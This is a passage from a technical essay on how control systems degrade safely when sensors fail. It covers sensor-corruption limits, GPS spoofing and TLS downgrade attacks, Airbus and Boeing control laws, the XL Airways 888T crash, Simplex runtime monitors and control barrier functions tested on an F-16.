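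Manufacturers are working on more direct warnings. Inside GNSS's *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* describes a Boeing system that looks for conflicts between GPS receivers, or between GPS data and the inertial units. It reports a conflict to the ground, which sends a message back to the crew. A German project supported by the European Space Agency would show suspected jamming or spoofing on the crew's electronic flight bag, initially for the A320. It would warn the crew but not remove the interference, and it was still in development in November 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026).

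### How many corrupted sensors a controller can tolerate

Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi answered this question for linear systems in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). Their model is

x(t+1) = A x(t),  yᵢ(t) = Cᵢ x(t) + eᵢ(t),

where x is the state of the machine, yᵢ is the reading of sensor i, and eᵢ is the attacker's addition to it. This addition is always zero for an untouched sensor and can be anything for a corrupted one. The attacker corrupts at most q sensors, and the set doesn't change. In this basic model there is no noise.

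A state is observable from a group of sensors if their readings over time fit only one state. The controller can recover the true state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if the state is still observable with any 2q sensors removed.

The proof is a counting argument. If two states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can make q of those sensors match the false state while the other q match the true one. The controller then can't tell which half is corrupted. If any two states differ on at least 2q + 1 sensors, the true state conflicts with at most q readings, and every other state conflicts with at least q + 1. The controller can therefore find the true state by choosing the one that conflicts with the fewest readings.

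The number of corrupted sensors, q, must therefore be less than half the total, so three sensors can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor and five at most two. Whether a set of sensors can tolerate that many depends on what they measure. For example, if a vehicle moves along a line at constant speed, its state is its position and speed. Two readings from a position sensor are enough to determine both, but a speed sensor never reveals the position.

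- Three position sensors tolerate one corruption, because any one of them is enough on its own.
- Two position sensors and one speed sensor tolerate none. If an attacker shifts one position reading by 10 km, the speed sensor fits both positions.
- Five position sensors tolerate two.
- Three position sensors and two speed sensors tolerate one. Removing any two leaves at least one position sensor, but removing four can leave only a speed sensor.

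For identical sensors, simple voting reaches the same limits, but the theorem also covers sensors that measure different quantities, where voting is impossible. A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite gives it one equation. With well-placed satellites, five are enough to detect one false signal, and six are enough to identify it, since removing two leaves four. Receivers have a check of this kind, but it is meant for a single faulty satellite. OPSGROUP points out that it cannot detect an attack in which all the signals are false but consistent with each other.

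The effect of an attack depends on how many sensors it can corrupt at once. Two GPS receivers on one aircraft can pick up the same false signals, and these may also mislead a hybrid inertial unit, so three seemingly independent sources can be wrong together. Deselecting GPS and the hybrid mode leaves the crew with sources that the false signals don't affect.

The same counting shows the tradeoff between forced reversion and deception. Suppose a controller has identical, noise-free sensors. It accepts a value only if enough of them agree on it, and otherwise reverts to a degraded mode.

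| Sensors | Readings that must agree | Corrupted sensors needed to force a reversion | Corrupted sensors needed to pass off a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of sensors. If the controller requires one more sensor to agree, an attacker must compromise one more sensor to deceive it but one fewer to force reversion. A designer who wants to make both harder needs to add sensors that the same attack doesn't reach.

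### Downgrade attacks on encrypted connections

According to OPSGROUP, one state jams the protected military GPS signal so that receivers fall back on the open civilian one, then fakes the civilian signal. Computer security specialists call this kind of move a downgrade attack and have dealt with it for decades in the protocols that encrypt web traffic.

A browser and a server begin by agreeing on a protocol version. For compatibility, many browsers used to retry with an older version if a connection failed, without telling the user. An attacker who could interrupt the traffic could make the newer versions fail until both sides settled on a weak one. *This POODLE Bites* (2014), by Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google, showed that an attacker could use this fallback to reach SSL 3.0, a version from 1996, and decrypt parts of the traffic, even though both sides supported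 better encryption.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standards, published one in 2015 under which a browser marks a retry as a fallback and a server that supports a newer version refuses it. Another standard that year prohibited SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped many weak options and has the server sign the whole negotiation so that the browser can detect tampering. A TLS 1.3 server that agrees to an older version also puts a marker in its reply, and a browser that supports TLS 1.3 must break off the connection when it finds the marker.

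Aviation can copy only part of this. The open civilian GPS signal carries no signature for a receiver to check. A browser can also refuse to connect, but an aircraft in flight still has to navigate, so it needs a usable fallback. EASA and IFALPA therefore want countries to keep ground beacons and instrument landing systems in operation. EASA also asks airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that the substitute for any inoperative system doesn't rely on satellite signals.

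## What the reduced modes keep, and how the switch is made

A fallback mode has to work without the data the controller has just rejected, and the data that remain depend on the fault. Airbus therefore gave the A330 several reduced modes, ranging from nearly full protection to control with only a hand-turned wheel and a pair of pedals. A fault can take the aircraft straight to a lower mode, skipping those in between.

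### The A330's control laws

In normal law, pulling or pushing the sidestick commands a load factor rather than a control surface position. The computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, as far as needed to produce that load factor. Moving the stick sideways similarly commands a rate of roll. When the pilot lets go, the computers hold a load factor of 1, so the aircraft keeps to its flight path even if its speed changes.

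Five protections limit what the pilot can command. The figures below come from Airbus's 2005 training manual for the A330 and A340. James Albright, who writes about aviation accidents, has published long extracts from it. With the flaps retracted, the computers keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5. They keep the nose between 15 degrees down and 30 degrees up, and the bank angle below 67 degrees, at which a level turn takes 2.5 g. Above the maximum operating speed, they add a nose-up command to the pilot's. The fifth protection limits the angle of attack.

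| Mode | Stick forward and back commands | Stick sideways commands | Protections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Load factor | Roll rate | All five |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor and bank angle, with weaker high-speed and low-speed functions |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of the roll surfaces on the wings | Load factor, with the weaker speed functions after some faults |
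| Direct law | Position of the elevators | Position of the roll surfaces | None |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing (a trim wheel controls pitch) | Nothing (pedals move the rudder) | None |

According to SKYbrary, a fault in one elevator or the loss of the flap position sensors leads to alternate 1, while the failure of both engines or two inertial units leads to alternate 2. Direct law follows if all three primary computers or all three inertial units fail. In alternate and direct law, a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack protection. Mechanical backup is for use while the computers restart after a total loss of power, and according to the training manual, crews are not meant to land with it.

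Load factor protection lasts longest, which is possible because accelerometers measure load factor without relying on the airflow. Pitch attitude protection is lost in alternate law even though the inertial units still measure the aircraft's attitude, so missing data doesn't explain every loss.

Alternate law, like normal law, holds the load factor at 1 when the pilot leaves the stick alone, which is riskier without the envelope protections. On a conventional airliner, a pilot holding altitude as the speed decays has to pull harder and harder, which warns that a stall is near. In alternate law the pilot feels no such cue. BEA explains that an A330 with too little thrust to keep its speed would eventually stall without anyone touching the stick. The certification authorities had accepted the missing cue because the aircraft had envelope protections.

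Alternate 2 is also awkward because the stick follows different rules in pitch and roll. In turbulence the pilot has to keep correcting the roll by hand, with a sensitive control, while the pitch needs almost no attention. BEA lists difficulty in combining the two among the possible reasons why the pilot of Air France 447 pulled the nose up while trying to level the wings.

### Why losing airspeed removes the angle-of-attack protection

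Losing the airspeed probes can disable angle-of-attack protection even when the angle-of-attack sensors still work. The safe angle changes with the Mach number, which the aircraft calculates from pressures measured by those probes.

According to BEA, the angle of attack that triggers the A330's stall warning is roughly constant below Mach 0.3, falls almost in a straight line up to about Mach 0.75, and then falls faster. At Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the aircraft's normal cruise angle. On Air France 447, ice made all three Mach values far too low for a few seconds, and the warning angle jumped to about 10 degrees. In later test flights under similar conditions, the aircraft shook so hard at 10 degrees that the test pilots considered the shaking a deterrent to going further. A protection using the same false Mach values would have allowed the pilot to reach that angle.

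The A330's design adds a second reason, because the angle of attack reaches the flight control computers through the same air data units as the airspeed. Once the computers have rejected all three units (see the section on voting), they can't use the angles either. Airbus has a further law to help crews recover from extreme attitudes. On the A320 family, one of its triggers is an angle of attack above 30 degrees, according to a manual quoted on the pilots' forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight*. Air France 447 reached an angle of attack of about 40 degrees without entering this law. According to BEA, with the air data rejected, only inertial measurements could have triggered it, and those never met the conditions.

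Airspeed also affects how far the computers should move the elevators. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the speed, so a deflection that suits 150 knots would be too strong at 300. When the A330 rejects all its air data, it enters alternate 2B law, which fixes some of the pitch settings at their values for 330 knots, the maximum speed with the flaps retracted. This is presumably the cautious choice, since it gives the smallest movements. A given deflection has about two-thirds as much effect at 272 knots as at 330, and about one-sixth as much at 136. BEA found that the fixed settings hardly change the handling in ordinary flight but can make the response unusual at very low speeds.

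Pilots may not have had an accurate description of which control law follows an air data failure. The 2005 training manual gives a triple air data failure as an example of what leads to direct law, but Air France 447 went into alternate 2B law and stayed there.

### Limits that a pilot can push through

The Boeing 777 has three flight control modes. In normal mode, four electronic units receive the pilot's inputs and pass them to three primary flight computers, which calculate the commands for the control surfaces and return them. In secondary mode, the same computers use simplified calculations. In direct mode, the electronic units bypass the computers and send the pilot's inputs straight to the surfaces.

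Nearly all the loss of function happens in one step, at the change to secondary mode. According to SKYbrary, this change disables the autopilot and removes or weakens envelope protection, yaw damping, gust suppression and compensation for uneven thrust. The aircraft handles much the same in direct mode. Pilots can select direct mode with a switch, whereas A320 crews with jammed vanes had to switch off air data units to force a reversion.

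The 777's limits only make the controls heavier, so a pilot can override a limit if they are sure it is wrong or are willing to overstress the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain.

The mountain example is the best case for Airbus's firm limits. The training manual says that airline pilots, who rarely think in terms of g, tend to pull hesitantly at first in an emergency and then too hard. With firm limits, a pilot can pull fully back at once and get the strongest pull-up the aircraft can safely make. This argument assumes that the data is right. On Qantas 72 it was wrong, and the pilots briefly lost control of the pitch. They could have tried to overpower a Boeing-style limit, but they would still have had to realise within a second or two that the aircraft was wrong.

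The choice also affects how much a reversion changes the pilot's job. An Airbus pilot can no longer safely pull the stick fully back, as they could a moment earlier. A 777 pilot could never rely on the aircraft to block a command, so losing the protection removes a cue but doesn't reverse the technique.

### Drones and process plants

Many small drones step down in a similar way. With satellite navigation, a multicopter brakes and hovers over one spot when the pilot releases the sticks. If the satellite signal fails, it commonly falls back to a mode that holds height, using a barometer, and keeps the drone level. If the height estimate fails too, it only holds its attitude, and the pilot controls the thrust directly. In either mode, a pilot who releases the sticks to stop the drone, which worked a moment earlier, lets it drift instead, because a level drone doesn't resist the wind. In a wind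 of 8 metres per second, it gradually picks up speed until it is moving with the air, and it can be more than 100 metres away within 20 seconds or so.

In a refinery or chemical plant, the safety system often reads three sensors and shuts the process down if two of them report a danger (two-out-of-three voting). When one sensor fails, the system has to change its rule. It can shut down if either remaining sensor reports a danger (one out of two), or only if both do (two out of two). If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, the one-out-of-two rule has a 0.01% chance of missing a real danger and about a 2% chance of a false shutdown. The two-out-of-two rule swaps those chances.

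| Voting rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |

With two working sensors left, the system can use one-out-of-two or two-out-of-two voting. One-out-of-two voting keeps the plant as safe as before, or slightly safer, but causes many more shutdowns. Most plants can stop safely, so this is usually acceptable for the hours it takes to replace a sensor. Two-out-of-two voting keeps production going but misses about 67 times as many real dangers as the original rule.

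### Starting the new controller where the old one stopped

The new mode also has to take over without a jolt, a property engineers call bumpless transfer. Many controllers compute their output from the present error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value, and from an accumulated term I, called the integrator:

u = K e + I, with dI/dt = Kᵢ e.

The integrator lets the controller hold a steady output, such as a constant elevator angle, when the error is zero. Suppose that an old controller is holding the elevators at 4 degrees, and that the new one has K = 0.5 and sees an error of 2 degrees in pitch. Its first term gives 1 degree. If its integrator starts at zero, the elevators jump from 4 degrees to 1. To prevent this, the designer sets the integrator at the moment of the switch, t₀, to whatever makes the outputs equal:

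I(t₀) = u_old(t₀) − K e(t₀).

Here that gives 4 − 1 = 3 degrees, and the elevators don't move at the switch.

A standby controller that runs in the background has the opposite problem. It keeps accumulating an error that it has no power to correct. With Kᵢ = 0.2 per second and a constant error of 2 degrees, its integrator grows by 0.4 degrees every second and by 24 degrees in a minute. Designers prevent this by feeding back the difference between the two outputs:

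dI/dt = Kᵢ e + (u_old − u_new)/T.

With T = 0.5 seconds, the standby output settles within 0.2 degrees of the active one.

Direct law has no integrator to set, because the stick position alone determines the elevator position. A designer can instead fade from the old output to the new one over a few seconds. Airbus aircraft do this routinely. On the ground the stick moves the elevators directly, and after take-off the computers gradually blend in the flight law. After a sensor fault, the old controller is usually unfit to keep running during the fade, so the fade has to start from its last output.

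The last output held at a handover may be unsuitable. Shortly before Air France 447's airspeed readings failed, the crew had selected a lower speed, and the automatic thrust had reduced power slightly to reach it. When the automatic thrust disconnected, a function called thrust lock kept the engines at 84% of full fan speed, but level flight needed 95%. In five of the 13 earlier airspeed incidents that BEA studied, thrust lock stayed on for more than a minute.

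### XL Airways 888T

The largest accumulated term on an airliner is the physical tilt of the horizontal stabiliser, the much bigger surface to which the elevators are attached. When the computers have to hold the elevators off-centre for some time, they slowly tilt the stabiliser until it provides the needed force and the elevators can return to centre. Airbus calls this automatic trim. If it stops, the stabiliser stays where it is.

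On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 left Perpignan, in southern France, on a flight to check its systems. XL Airways Germany had leased it from Air New Zealand and was about to return it after a repaint. Two XL pilots were flying, and an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit took them through the list of checks. Four other people were on board. The account below comes from BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), much of which Albright reproduces.

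Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of the three. The water froze during the cruise at 32,000 feet. The two vanes stopped within about two minutes of each other, at local angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal for that stage of the flight. David and Sartorius (2011), both BEA investigators, note in *Hands across the sea* that the two were symmetrically placed on either side of the fuselage. The third vane kept working, but because the frozen pair agreed, the monitoring detected no fault and the aircraft stayed in normal law.

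One comparison did reveal the fault. The aircraft calculates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight less the fuel burned. The two results no longer matched, and a message to check the gross weight appeared on a cockpit screen. The crew didn't notice the message, which did not mention the sensors.

One of the last items on the list was a check of the low-speed protections, in which the pilots were to slow the aircraft until the computers stopped it from slowing further. The airline had based its programme on an Airbus manual written for test crews, which puts this check at 14,000 feet. The XL crew had not been trained as a test crew. An air traffic controller had refused their earlier requests for manoeuvres, and they had been rearranging the programme as they went. The captain first suggested postponing or dropping the low-speed check, then began it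 on the approach, at about 4,000 feet.

He closed the throttles and levelled off at 3,000 feet and 136 knots. The display shows the speeds at which the protections should act, but the computers were calculating them from the frozen angle-of-attack readings, so the marks slid down the scale as the aircraft slowed. The crew waited for protections that could not activate. In 35 seconds the speed fell to 99 knots, and the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 4.4 degrees nose-up to 11.2, its electrical limit.

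Automatic trim on Airbus aircraft normally stops at the angle of attack where the protection begins. On this flight the measured angles stayed near their cruise value, which is presumably why the trim ran to its limit. The frozen vanes therefore disabled both the protection and the stop that would have kept the stabiliser in a moderate position. A second stop based on airspeed, which the aircraft was still measuring, might have halted the trim earlier.

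The third vane then triggered the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, as the standard technique required. The aircraft rolled left and then right. Ten seconds after the warning began, the computers changed from normal law to direct law. The automatic trim was now off, with the stabiliser still at its nose-up limit.

In this situation, the pilots see an amber message, "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", which means they should turn the trim wheel by hand. It appears on the main flight display below the line showing the autopilot's modes, according to an Airbus manual quoted in *AF 447 Thread No. 6*, another forum discussion. Nobody on board reacted to the message, and the captain never touched the wheel, though turning it would have overridden any electrical command.

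The engines hang below the wings, so full thrust pushed the nose up. The tilted stabiliser also pushed it up, with more force as the speed rose. With the stick fully forward, the aircraft briefly levelled at 138 knots. The captain released the stick, the nose came up again, and a second full push couldn't stop it. Thirty-five seconds after the first stall warning, the nose was 52 degrees above the horizon. The computers changed to the law for extreme attitudes, which has no automatic trim either. The speed dropped below 40 knots, and the aircraft fell and hit the sea 62 seconds after the warning first sounded, killing all seven people on board.

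According to the accident archive BAAA, the official contributing factors include the low height of the check and the crew's failure to recognise the stabiliser's position, use the trim wheel or reduce thrust. IFALPA writes that crews usually have only indirect signs of where the trim is, and that in numerous accidents and incidents they never tried the trim or did so only after one or two minutes. On this flight, the recording ended 52 seconds after the change to direct law.

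The stabiliser's position had suited an aircraft flying slowly at idle thrust, but it no longer did once the captain had made the required response to the stall warning. An actuator that holds its last position during a reversion avoids a jolt, but it may also leave the pilot a large correction to make by hand when the workload is highest. David and Sartorius report that BEA issued four recommendations, including one on the consequences of changes in the control laws and another on how crews recover from an approaching stall.

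### Returning to normal

Sensors often recover. In the 13 incidents BEA studied, the longest unbroken period of false airspeed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds. The controller then needs a rule for restoring the normal mode, and a single threshold is a poor one. Suppose a controller switches to a reduced mode when two probes differ by more than 20 knots and returns to the normal mode when they differ by less. If the real difference stays near 20 knots, the measured difference has random errors of 3 knots, and the controller compares the probes once a second, it will change mode about 30 times a minute.

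Hysteresis means using a stricter threshold for returning to the normal mode than for leaving it. If the controller may return only when the difference falls below 8 knots, random errors of that size will bring the difference below that threshold about once in nine hours. Designers usually also require the data to stay good for a set time before the controller returns.

Switching repeatedly between modes can be worse than staying in a degraded one. On the A330, the sidestick commands a roll rate in normal law and a control surface position in alternate 2, a degraded law. If the law changes while the pilot is correcting a roll, the stick position is wrong for the new law, and the pilot's next correction may come after the law has changed back.

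The switching can make the machine unstable even without a pilot. Let V measure the size of a disturbance, and suppose that V shrinks at a rate λ in either mode. The two modes weigh the parts of a disturbance differently, so at each switch V may grow by a factor of up to μ. The disturbance is certain to die out only if the time between switches is longer than

ln μ / λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, that is 2.8 seconds. If the controller switches every second, V can grow by a factor of about 2.4 with each switch, even though each mode is stable on its own.

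The simplest fix is to latch, as the A330's redesigned software does when it rejects an air data unit. The A330's rule for a sudden drop in airspeed is slightly looser. The aircraft first enters alternate 2 for a short trial period, then returns to normal law if the voted speeds at the start and end of that period are within 50 knots. Otherwise it stays in alternate law. In 12 of the 13 incidents the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, and in the other the change was temporary.

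On Airbus aircraft, the autopilot and automatic thrust come back only when a pilot presses a button. The flight directors, which display guidance bars, can come back by themselves, as they did on Air France 447. Requiring a button press keeps the autopilot and automatic thrust from repeatedly switching on and off, but when false airspeed readings agree, the pilot has hardly better evidence than the computers that the data is sound.

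Latching means that a few minutes of ice can leave a crew without protections for the rest of a long flight. The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 incidents. BEA attributes all nine warnings to flying at cruise Mach in turbulence under alternate law, where a gust can use up the 1.5-degree margin. It links only one to a clear movement of the controls. Five crews responded by descending, which gave them a wider margin.

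## Calculating a smaller envelope that is still safe

When an A330 leaves normal law, its computers mostly drop protections. A controller with worse data can instead keep a protection and tighten its limit enough that the protection still works with the remaining data. For example, a car whose cameras have lost range can drive more slowly so that it can still stop in time.

A tighter limit helps only if the machine can still operate inside it. Always applying the angle-of-attack limit for fast cruise, which is the lowest, could in principle protect an A330 that had lost its Mach number, but it would also stop the aircraft from slowing down, because the wing needs larger angles at low speed.

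### Braking within the visible road

Suppose a car travels at speed v, its controller takes τ seconds to react, and its brakes then slow it at a rate a. Its stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/2a.

If d is the length of road the car can see, the highest speed from which it can stop within that length is

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad).

With a = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, a view of 150 m allows about 36 m/s (131 km/h), and a view of 40 m allows about 18 m/s (64 km/h). In both cases, a controller that never exceeds the allowed speed can stop the car before it reaches anything standing on the road.

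The promise also depends on the road surface. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives a friction coefficient of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Multiplying the coefficient by 9.8 gives the maximum braking deceleration in m/s², so braking at 5 m/s² is below the limit on a dry road but impossible on ice.

| Braking | Highest safe speed, 150 m view | Highest safe speed, 40 m view |
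|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 36 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 29 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 17 m/s | 8 m/s |

The reaction time includes how long the car's software takes to detect and classify an object. If that takes half a second longer, the safe speed with a 40 m view and good brakes falls from 17.7 to 15.6 m/s.

A car travelling at 36 m/s when its view shrinks to 40 m can no longer guarantee that it will stop within the distance it can see. If there is a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead, the car hits it at about 33 m/s. Even with full braking, the car needs about 4.2 seconds and 119 m to slow to the speed that a 40 m view allows.

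How much this matters depends on why the view shrank. If a sensor failed, the car had just scanned 150 m of clear road. By braking to a stop immediately, it stays on road it has already scanned. This keeps it from hitting stationary obstacles, but not necessarily a pedestrian who steps out before it stops.

When a car approaches a bend or a fog bank, the far end of the visible road stays roughly where it is, so the view shrinks only as fast as the car moves. To stay at the safe speed, the car must brake at a rate of av/(v + aτ), which is always less than a. At 36 m/s that is 4.7 m/s², close to the limit. The car can therefore stay at the safe speed if it starts slowing as soon as its view starts to shrink. To slow at a gentler 2 m/s², it would have to start about 250 m before the point where the view is down to 40 m. That is further than it can see, so it would need advance warning from a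 map, a weather report or a car ahead.

In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a blocked view as a switch from a clear mode to a blocked mode, whose safe states are a subset of the clear mode's. They distinguish reactive planners, which respond after detecting a new mode, from proactive planners, which keep a workable plan for each mode that may come. In their review, they find that vehicles handle their own faults, such as a failed sensor, mostly reactively.

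Full proactive protection limits a car's speed even while all its sensors are working. Suppose the main sensor has a range of 150 m and the backup has a range of 40 m. To be safe against moving hazards at the moment the main sensor fails, the car could never exceed 18 m/s, even in clear weather. A backup with a range of 100 m would raise this limit to 29 m/s. If no useful speed is safe with the remaining sensors, the car has to head for a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

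### A simple controller behind a complex one

The braking rule is easy to check, but the software that drives an automated car is not. In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to combine the two that became known as the Simplex architecture. The combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

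Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can run the fast program, allow it only to rearrange the list, and quickly check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

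There is often no way to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the complex controller's command is accepted. In his example, the Boeing 777, the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the secondary controller's stability envelope, so the abilities of the reduced mode limit what the normal mode may do.

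Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, state the condition formally. Runtime assurance is the general name for designs in which a trusted monitor can override a complex controller while the machine is running. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as all those in which a car has not hit a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 mph is still in A, although a crash is certain. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set S of recoverable states. If F(x, u) is the state that follows x after command u, and b(x) is the simple controller's command, S must satisfy

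S ⊆ A, and F(x, b(x)) ∈ S for every x in S.

At each step, the monitor passes on the complex controller's command u if F(x, u) is in S, and otherwise issues b(x). If the machine starts in S, it stays there, because either the monitor has checked that the next state is in S or the simple controller keeps it there by the second condition. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller could be a human pilot or a neural network.

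Suppose a car with the same brakes and reaction time as before is travelling at 30 m/s, 108 m from a stationary obstacle. Its stopping distance is 105 m. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the complex controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 105 m from the obstacle after the next step, so the monitor allows it. The step after that would take it to 102 m, so the monitor brakes instead. This leaves no room for error in the measured distance, so designers make the monitor switch earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink S by the greatest rate at which the state can change, multiplied by the length of a step.

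The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum time under the simple controller, so that the machine has settled before the complex one resumes. A minimum time is also the remedy for a controller that switches modes too often.

For a complicated machine, S may be too hard to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the machine under the simple controller for the next few seconds and check that it stays in A and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. For a car, that set can be standing still, and for an aeroplane, circling at a constant height. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

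The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and starts that manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

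The designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In tests in 1995, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until only 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

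### What the monitor has to measure

In the car example, the monitor needs the distance to the nearest obstacle or to the end of the visible road, the car's speed, and the available grip. It doesn't need lane markings, traffic signs or predictions of what other drivers will do. A monitor can therefore keep working after the complex controller has lost much of its data, but only if the few measurements it needs are reliable.

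If the inertial navigation unit failed, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required that the system not act if a supporting subsystem has failed. This means a sensor fault can remove the safety monitor, just as it can remove other envelope protections. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor that looks for missing, outdated or implausible signals and keeps the safety monitor from acting on them.

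If the monitor and the complex controller share a sensor, one fault can cause errors in both, as the frozen vanes did in the protection and the speed display on the XL Airways flight.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function (see the first section) intervenes gradually as the margin h shrinks.

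Take the same car approaching an obstacle at distance D, and leave out the reaction time. The margin is h = D − v²/2a, the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at a rate b, the margin shrinks at v(1 − b/a) metres per second. A filter that allows the car to lose at most a fraction k of the margin per second therefore requires

b ≥ a(1 − kh/v).

At 30 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second, the filter requires no braking at 150 m from the obstacle, 2.5 m/s² at 120 m and the full 5 m/s² at 90 m. The simple monitor would let the car keep its speed until 90 m and would then apply full braking.

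If the distance reading may be up to 10 m too long, the filter has to subtract 10 m from the margin. It then requires braking at 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s² at an indicated 120 m, and full braking from an indicated 100 m. The safety guarantee still holds, but over a smaller envelope.

Dean and colleagues give the general form of this correction. With every term calculated from the estimated state, and with ε as the largest possible measurement error, a command u must satisfy

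dh/dt − ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h),

where c₁ and c₂ express how steeply the terms change with the state. The term c₂‖u‖ makes large commands more costly, because an error about the state can also be an error about what a command will do.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the correction on a Segway. In simulation, the Segway tried to drive towards a limit at 1 m/s while its position reading was wrong by 0.4 m. It crossed the limit after three seconds with an ordinary filter, but stayed inside with the correction. The researchers then ran the corrected filter on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera, which was the first hardware test of the method.

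If the error bound is large, the controller may have no permitted command left. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this by adding a backup controller, much as Simplex does. It proves that the true state stays inside the original set as long as the estimated state stays inside a tightened one, and that the tightened set always leaves at least one safe command, even with actuator limits.

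The envelope can also shrink from two sides. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) concerns drones that search the sea without satellite navigation. They must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and close enough together to maintain their position estimates. For each pair, the filter adds the two drones' uncertainty radii. Suppose two drones must stay between 10 and 60 m apart. If each is uncertain by 5 m, both limits tighten by 10 m, so the estimated distance must stay between 20 and 50 m. If each is uncertain by more than 12.5 m, no estimated distance is guaranteed safe, and the drones need a different mode.

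### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a filter based on barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, in September 2024. It was the first use of such a filter on a full-size aeroplane. The filter blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

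Here h is the smallest margin that would remain if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. λ is almost zero far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it is one at the limit, where the pilot's command has no effect.

The team flew 14 test points in five flights, and the pilots tried to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and behind a virtual fence. In the altitude test the pilot always kept some control, though the aircraft bobbed up and down when he pushed against a limit. The load factor exceeded its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed.

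All 14 test points succeeded, which is good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft with a pilot who resists it. It is much weaker evidence about degraded modes, because the tests varied the limits and the pilot's commands but not the quality of the data. The model also assumed no wind and an angle of attack of zero. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding a limit on angle of attack, the measurement that failed on the Airbus flights described earlier.

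An earlier version of the filter stopped a small four-rotor drone from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

### Certificates that depend on the quality of the data

The methods so far concern one controller and its measurements. In a factory or a group of cooperating vehicles, the data may come from another manufacturer's machine, and the safety of the whole system depends on which guarantees that machine can currently meet. Schneider and Trapp worked out how to specify conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, and turn them into models that machines can evaluate during operation.

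A certificate lists several possible guarantees, each with a logical formula that gives its conditions. Each condition is either a fact the machine checks itself or a demand that other machines must meet. Engineers analyse every guarantee in advance, and during operation the software works out which ones currently apply.

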